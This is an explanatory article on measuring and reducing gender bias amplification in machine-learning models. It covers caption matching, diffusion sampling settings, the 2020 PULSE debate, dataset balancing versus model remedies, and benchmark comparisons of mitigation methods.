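Matching the captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The 0.68 in the fifth row overstates how well the model reproduces its data, because a prompt such as "a female mechanic" specifies the gender. The 2.05 in the last row is a fairer measure. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations that leaned toward one gender in the training images and the other in the generated images, so the rows may not all average over the same occupations.

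The choice of training images for the comparison can also change the sign of the result. In the paper's example, women make up 25% of all training images of engineers but 10% of those whose captions have no gender words. If 15% of the engineers a generator drew were women, it would amplify bias by 10 points on the first comparison and reduce it by 5 on the second.

The matched captions are better for testing whether the model distorts what it learned, and most of the 12.6 points seem to come from something other than such distortion. Someone who types "an engineer" still gets a smaller share of women than the training images of engineers contain, and the full set of captions is better for measuring that difference.

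Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the gender balance of the images. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. Even with the best-matched captions, mean amplification was 1.1 points for one prompt and 8.7 for another, so testing a single prompt isn't enough.

### Sampling settings

A further complication is that the output of a trained generator depends on its settings. Roos and colleagues studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image appears. At each step, the network estimates how to change the image, and guidance adjusts this estimate:

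$$\tilde s = s_{\text{prompt}} + w\,(s_{\text{prompt}} - s_{\text{no prompt}})$$

Here $s_{\text{prompt}}$ is the network's estimate with the prompt, $s_{\text{no prompt}}$ is its estimate without one, and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. At $w=0$ the model follows the prompt with no extra push toward images typical of it.

Increasing the number of steps, like raising $w$, could make the same trained model go from reducing bias to amplifying it. In one test, Roos and colleagues trained a generator on handwritten digits, 90% of which had a background colour that matched the digit. The share of generated digits with the matching colour was below 90% with few steps and above 90% with many.

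They suspect that large steps cause early errors, which push some images toward rarer combinations before later steps clean them up. Adding fresh noise during generation increased the bias, but only while the model seems to be settling the colour. They think this happens because most paths lead to a typical image, so a random jump between paths usually lands on one of those. They didn't test either explanation directly.

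The digits are better evidence of amplification than the faces in the same study, because the paper gives two figures for the share of training faces that fit the bias (young women and old men). The share is 95% in the text but 99.5% in a figure caption. If 97% of a generator's faces fit the bias, it would be amplifying the bias if the first figure is correct, but reducing it if the second is.

Roos and colleagues didn't estimate the bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1's training data, because of the mismatch between captions and prompts that Seshadri and colleagues had found. The share of men among its generated lawyers rose with more steps, but without a training figure this is a change in bias, not a measurement of amplification. Developers could still reduce the skew somewhat by using fewer steps, with little loss of quality, because the pictures stopped improving after a moderate number of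 steps while the share of men kept rising. Two scores for the same generator are therefore comparable only if the guidance, the number of steps and the amount of added noise were the same.

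## Choosing between correcting the data and correcting the model

Whether to correct the data or the model depends on what the output should match. If it only has to match the skew in the training data, changing the model or adjusting its predictions can be enough. If that skew is itself unacceptable, developers have to change the data or aim for a different ratio. Researchers have argued more about where bias comes from, which also matters because a remedy aimed at the wrong cause can leave the bias in place.

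### The 2020 dispute about data

In June 2020, a programmer published an online demonstration of PULSE, a Duke University model that turns a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. When someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a picture of a white man. VentureBeat reported that it also gave white features to Asian women. According to Synced (2020), the dispute began on 20 June, when Brad Wyble of Penn State University called the Obama picture a sign of the dangers of bias in AI. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that PULSE had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

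Timnit Gebru, who then worked on AI ethics at Google, answered: "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the posts that followed. LeCun denied having said that data are the only cause of bias and listed others, including the model's architecture, the training objective and the way people use the system. But he maintained that data had become the main source once networks began to learn from raw pixels instead of hand-designed features. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the model each category equally often during training.

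The Senegal example is LeCun's best argument. It is a good reason to think that the data determine the direction of the bias, but it doesn't show whether PULSE amplified that bias. To find out, someone would have to compare the share of white faces in PULSE's output with the share in its training photographs, and the posts don't include that comparison.

LeCun also wrote that choosing one kind of network over another won't make a system favour a certain type of person. The choice probably doesn't determine which group is favoured, since nothing in a deep network's design favours women. But it can affect how much a skew grows. Among image generators trained on the same mostly female faces, the deeper ones exaggerated the female majority more.

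El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher in the exchange, pointed to the training objective. Suppose a model has to give one number for every cook of unclear gender, where 0 means a man and 1 means a woman, and 67% of these cooks are women. If training minimises the average squared error, the best answer is 0.67, which preserves the proportion. If it minimises the average absolute error, an answer of $c$ costs

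$$0.67(1-c)+0.33c = 0.67-0.34c$$

so the best answer is 1, and every cook becomes a woman. El Mhamdi expected the opposite pattern for PULSE, with squared error favouring the majority. The simple case goes against his example but supports his general point that the same data can produce different skews.

Balancing the data has since had a fair test on COCO and Google's WebLI. It made the models' output less skewed, but a good deal of bias remained. Another participant, Alex Rubinsteyn, objected that equalising the categories is itself an algorithmic choice, which makes the two camps less distinct than they look.

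In a workshop talk quoted by Last Week in AI, Gebru said that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics. On that view, a model can match its data perfectly and still do harm, and one possible remedy is not to build it.

### Bias from design choices

Sara Hooker's *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) makes the fullest case for correcting the model. Hooker argues that no algorithm is impartial, and that recognising this opens up remedies that take less work than collecting better data. Resampling or reweighting the data is costly and requires someone to know in advance which sensitive features cause the bias, and to have complete labels for those features and for everything that can stand in for them.

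For cooking, this means labelling gender as well as the aprons, children and hairnets that reveal it. Few datasets have labels this detailed. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* adds that a perfectly balanced dataset is often impossible to obtain, because data about people reflect existing inequalities. *Bias in the Machine* warns that even with good labels, a system may still use another feature as a proxy for the sensitive one.

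Hooker gives two examples of design choices that affect accuracy for underrepresented groups: training length and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any single person in its data. The evidence on training length is strong, since Bachoc and colleagues found that models can take several times as long to learn a rare group as to reach good overall accuracy.

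Hooker's two conditions also count against many ways of correcting the model. Adversarial training and training a separate classifier for each gender both need a gender label for every training photograph. Adversarial training doesn't need the list of stand-ins, but neither does generating images of a man and a woman for each scene, which corrects the data. So the argument is strong against balancing by counting labels, but it doesn't show that every model remedy is better than every data remedy.

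### Correlations that balancing can't remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing always does too little or too much. They write about language models and give the example of a tiny set of film reviews in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases, and it will then misclassify "not very good".

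Balancing pairs of words as well would leave a model nothing to learn from in a set this small, because the pairs are the only remaining signal and each would have to appear with both labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend this to any dataset, arguing that balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, removes all the information. They leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would be useful.

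Only half of this argument applies to gender bias. Some correlations will remain, because it is impractical to balance gender against every combination of objects. But balancing gender needn't destroy what the model should learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky balance words against the answer, whereas someone correcting an activity model can balance gender against the activity and leave pans as closely linked to cooking as before.

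They also argue that many correlations are worth keeping as default knowledge, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive gifts. For social biases, however, they accept that balancing is desirable but still consider it limited.

Their most useful suggestion is to let models decline to answer. They gave a language model trained to classify film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." Whether the writer was pleased is unclear, but the model classified the sentence as positive with 99.99% confidence. As they acknowledge, one example doesn't show how common this is. Still, the gender of the cook seen from behind is also unclear, and a model that can answer "unclear" doesn't have to guess it from the kitchen.

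### Not predicting gender at all

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky think that very few systems have a good reason to predict gender and that the others should stop predicting it, which would also end task-to-gender amplification.

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* supports this position by showing that a classifier can predict gender better than chance from an image's average colour alone. A model's label of "man" may therefore reflect only a large amount of grass in the photograph.

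The main objection to dropping gender from a model's output is that some uses call for it. A service that describes photographs to blind people, for example, may have a reason to mention gender. A developer who does drop it still has to check for gender-to-task amplification, ideally with self-reported gender labels.

### Remedies tested side by side

In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Dora Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of correcting the data and three ways of correcting the model on the same photographs. They used labels for 52 objects in COCO, and labels for 361 activities and for indoor or outdoor scenes in imSitu. Women made up 30.9% of the labelled people in COCO and 40.7% in imSitu. Each result is the average of five training runs of a ResNet-50.

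Data repair trains the model on a selected subset of the data. In the table, "single" is the 2017 measure and "combinations" is the multi-attribute measure with absolute values. Both are multiplied by 100.

| Remedy | COCO precision | COCO single | COCO combinations | imSitu precision | imSitu single | imSitu combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | −0.6 | 14.5 | 67.1 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
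| Oversampling | 51.5 | 1.1 | 14.0 | 66.3 | −4.5 | 35.8 |
| Data repair | 48.5 | 0.3 | 17.2 | 62.3 | −1.8 | 16.2 |
| RBA | 50.7 | 3.8 | 14.9 | 54.7 | −1.4 | 35.4 |
| Adversarial training | 59.0 | −0.7 | 17.1 | 58.1 | 4.1 | 38.7 |
| Separate classifiers | 56.1 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 69.6 | 10.2 | 37.5 |

The paper's best-known conclusion is that correcting amplification from single labels can increase amplification from combinations of labels. Its main example is data repair on COCO, where the single-label score moved from −0.6 to 0.3 while the score for combinations rose from 14.5 to 17.2. This is a poor example because the original model didn't amplify single labels on average, so there was nothing to repair. The paper treats 0.3 as an improvement only because it is closer to zero than −0.6.

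imSitu is a better test, since the original model did amplify there. Oversampling, data repair and RBA all removed the single-label amplification, and all three also lowered the score for combinations in the table. The warning holds up better for task-to-gender amplification from combinations. Data repair raised that score from 20.6 to 24.2, a much smaller rise than RBA caused, while oversampling left it almost unchanged at 20.1. Part of either rise could be movement toward an even split. It is still worth checking combinations after any remedy, but the benchmark doesn't establish that fixing single labels usually makes them worse.

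The results also don't settle whether to correct the data or the model. Separate classifiers had the lowest amplification score for combinations of labels on COCO but quadrupled single-label amplification on imSitu. Adversarial training raised precision by more than five points on COCO and lowered it by nine on imSitu. Zhao and colleagues also gave the separate classifiers each person's labelled gender at test time, which a product would rarely have. This advantage made their task-to-gender score zero by construction.

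Another weakness is that every method ran with the settings from its original paper, although those papers used different models and data. A method might have done badly only because its settings didn't suit the new task.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) dealt with that problem by tuning 13 methods separately on each of seven image collections, which took over 10,000 hours of processor time. They tuned ordinary training just as carefully. They then checked whether each method improved accuracy for both groups in a collection, such as men and women.

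Carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of the specialised methods. The best alternative was RandAugment, which wasn't designed to reduce bias. It makes random changes to the training photographs, such as rotating them or shifting their colours.

The table shows six of the methods. The middle column gives the paper's count of collections where both groups did better than with ordinary training, and the last column gives a count based on the paper's average results.

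| Method | Both groups more accurate | Accuracy gap narrower |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Resampling | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Adversarial training | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Separate classifiers | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Training that represents pictures with the same label alike across groups | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Penalty on differences between groups | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that augmentation improves both fairness and accuracy. In their results, it did improve accuracy for both groups, but the gap between them widened slightly in five of the seven collections because the better-served group gained more. The penalty usually narrowed the gap but never improved accuracy for both groups. Which result is better depends on whether the worse-served group needs fewer errors or the same number of errors as everyone else.

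Two other findings are reasons to be more cautious about the earlier evidence. The Waterbirds dataset contains no people, and its "groups" are birds shown against land and birds shown against water. Ten of the 13 methods raised accuracy on Waterbirds, but only two did on CelebA's photographs of celebrities. Tan and colleagues suspect that datasets like Waterbirds make bias look easier to fix than it is, and results on coloured digits deserve the same caution. Separately, a method that retrains only the last layer improved results for both groups on all seven sets of photographs used to choose its settings, but on only two of the seven test sets.

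Tan and colleagues also tested models from 2024 and 2025 that handle images and text. Larger versions weren't consistently fairer. From the smallest version to the largest, the average accuracy gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points for LLaVA-1.6 but shrank from 10.5 to 3.2 for Gemma 3. Someone who can't retrain a model should therefore test several rather than assume the largest is the fairest.

These are accuracy gaps, and amplification may not shrink with them. Dwivedi and colleagues compared training methods on recognising gender in CelebA, where lipstick is a strong clue. Compared with ordinary training, an earlier method, BAdd, raised accuracy on faces that go against the lipstick pattern from 89.1% to 93.0%, but it also raised the Scaled Bias Amplification score from 0.37 to 1.39. Their own method reached 94.5% accuracy on these faces but barely reduced amplification, with a score of 0.35.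 It improved both measures much more on COCO, where accuracy on people whose gender goes against the usual pattern for sports objects rose from 64.6% to 83.9% and the amplification score fell from 0.84 to 0.10.

Their method first trains one small network to recognise each known clue and mixes what these networks find into the main model. It then discards those networks and penalises the main model for changing in the directions that the clues revealed. Someone must label each clue in the training data, so this way of correcting the model depends on the labels that Hooker says are usually missing.

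Neither comparison settles whether to correct the data or the model, since Tan and colleagues didn't measure amplification and Dwivedi and colleagues didn't test balanced data. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) should make better comparisons easier. It released a common framework for running 12 methods on seven datasets, because inconsistent testing had made published results hard to compare.

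### What the output should match

A model with zero amplification is as skewed as the data it is compared with, so choosing the comparison matters at least as much as choosing the remedy. Wang and Russakovsky showed how much the comparison matters when they tested the language model FitBERT. The model chose pronouns to fit occupations and also occupations to fit pronouns, and they scored the same outputs against four comparison figures.

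| Comparison figure | Task-to-gender | Gender-to-task |
|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally common | 0.137 ± 0.023 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally common | 0.091 ± 0.015 | 0.006 ± 0.004 |
| Wikipedia | 0.037 ± 0.031 | 0.000 ± 0.004 |
| US labour statistics, 2016 | −0.125 ± 0.003 | −0.009 ± 0.005 |

The underlying model learned partly from Wikipedia, so only the Wikipedia row comes close to measuring amplification in the original sense, and its result is barely distinguishable from zero. Wang and Russakovsky found that FitBERT leans toward "he" in general, which exaggerates the skew for some occupations and reduces it for others. The average in the last row hides both effects, so it doesn't show that FitBERT reduces bias.

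Most of these blanks have no correct pronoun, so we can't use measurement to determine which row is right. A company that writes job advertisements might reasonably want an even split, while a historian reconstructing damaged letters might prefer the ratios of the period.

COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, barely amplified bias between two racial groups. But among people who did not reoffend, the share it classified as high risk (the false positive rate) differed widely between the groups at all realistic thresholds for "high risk".

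Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and that 500 people reoffend in group A and 300 in group B.

| Group | Reoffend | Called high risk | Correctly | Wrongly | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 350 | 150 | 150/500 = 30% |
| B | 300 | 300 | 210 | 90 | 90/700 = 13% |

The tool labels as many people high risk in each group as reoffend, so amplification is zero. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags do reoffend. Yet someone in group A who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high risk as someone in group B who won't. When reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool can't have the same precision, the same false positive rate and the same share of missed reoffenders in both, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

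The labels are also a problem because they usually come from arrest records, which depend on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes. A tool that matches these labels exactly may reproduce biased policing. Wang and Russakovsky also note that help or supervision can change a person's risk. They conclude that matching the training data shouldn't be the goal here.

The best argument for measuring amplification is that it isolates what the model adds to the bias in its training data, which other fairness measures can miss. In an example from Wang and Russakovsky, 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting, and a model labels all the men correctly but makes four mistakes about the women. If it wrongly labels four women as painting, it strengthens the association between women and painting. If it misses four women who are painting, it weakens that association. The accuracy gap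 between men and women is 10 points in both cases, but gender-to-task amplification is 0.05 in the first and −0.05 in the second.

Whether a model amplifies bias is the right question when the labels record something plainly true or false, such as whether a photograph contains a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of detecting automated accounts on social media, where a detector might be biased against names from certain regions. An account either is automated or isn't, so a detector that exaggerates the link between automation and a region is making mistakes. Amplification is much less informative for sentencing, lending or hiring, where the labels may record past unfairness, and for text or image generation, where there may be no right answer.

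Even for object recognition, a single average across labels may not be suitable. Dora Zhao and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the labels that matter for the system's intended use, such as frisbees and tennis rackets at an athletics event.

### Which remedy to try first

If the gender ratios in the training data are an acceptable target, it makes sense to start with the change that is easiest to undo, usually adjusting a threshold or rewording the output. If they aren't, removing amplification will only make the model's predictions match the unwanted skew more closely, so the work has to start with changing the data or setting a new target ratio. Every check in the table needs labelled photographs that were not used to choose the remedy.

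| Situation found | First remedy to try | Check that would show it failed |
|---|---|---|
| No use of the system requires gender | Stop predicting it | Predicted activities or objects still differ more between men and women than the true labels do |
| The model over-predicts one gender everywhere | Reset the gender threshold | The average is near zero, but individual objects still have large errors in opposite directions |
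| Amplification disappears when the probabilities are added up | Allow "unclear" as an answer | The model answers "unclear" much more often for one gender, or still favours the majority when it does answer |
| Amplification remains in the probabilities | Retune the ordinary model, including its size and training length | Amplification stays the same across several new training runs |
| The skew in the data is itself unacceptable | Balance the data for the labels that matter most | Gender is easier to guess from the yes-or-no predictions than from the balanced labels |
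| The labels are balanced, but the predictions favour one gender | Train on a generated man and woman for each scene, or use adversarial training | Gender-to-task gaps remain on real photographs |
| Single labels are fine, but combinations are skewed | Balance the few combinations that matter in use | Growth in skew continues for those combinations, or appears in others |
| There is little amplification, but one group gets more errors | Add random changes to the training photographs | Accuracy rises for both groups, but the worse-served group still has too many errors |
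| Another company controls the model | Compare several models, prompts and settings | The ranking changes with a new set of photographs or prompts |
| The labels record past decisions, or there is no right answer | Agree on a target before changing anything | The result changes sign under another defensible target, or error rates differ widely between groups |
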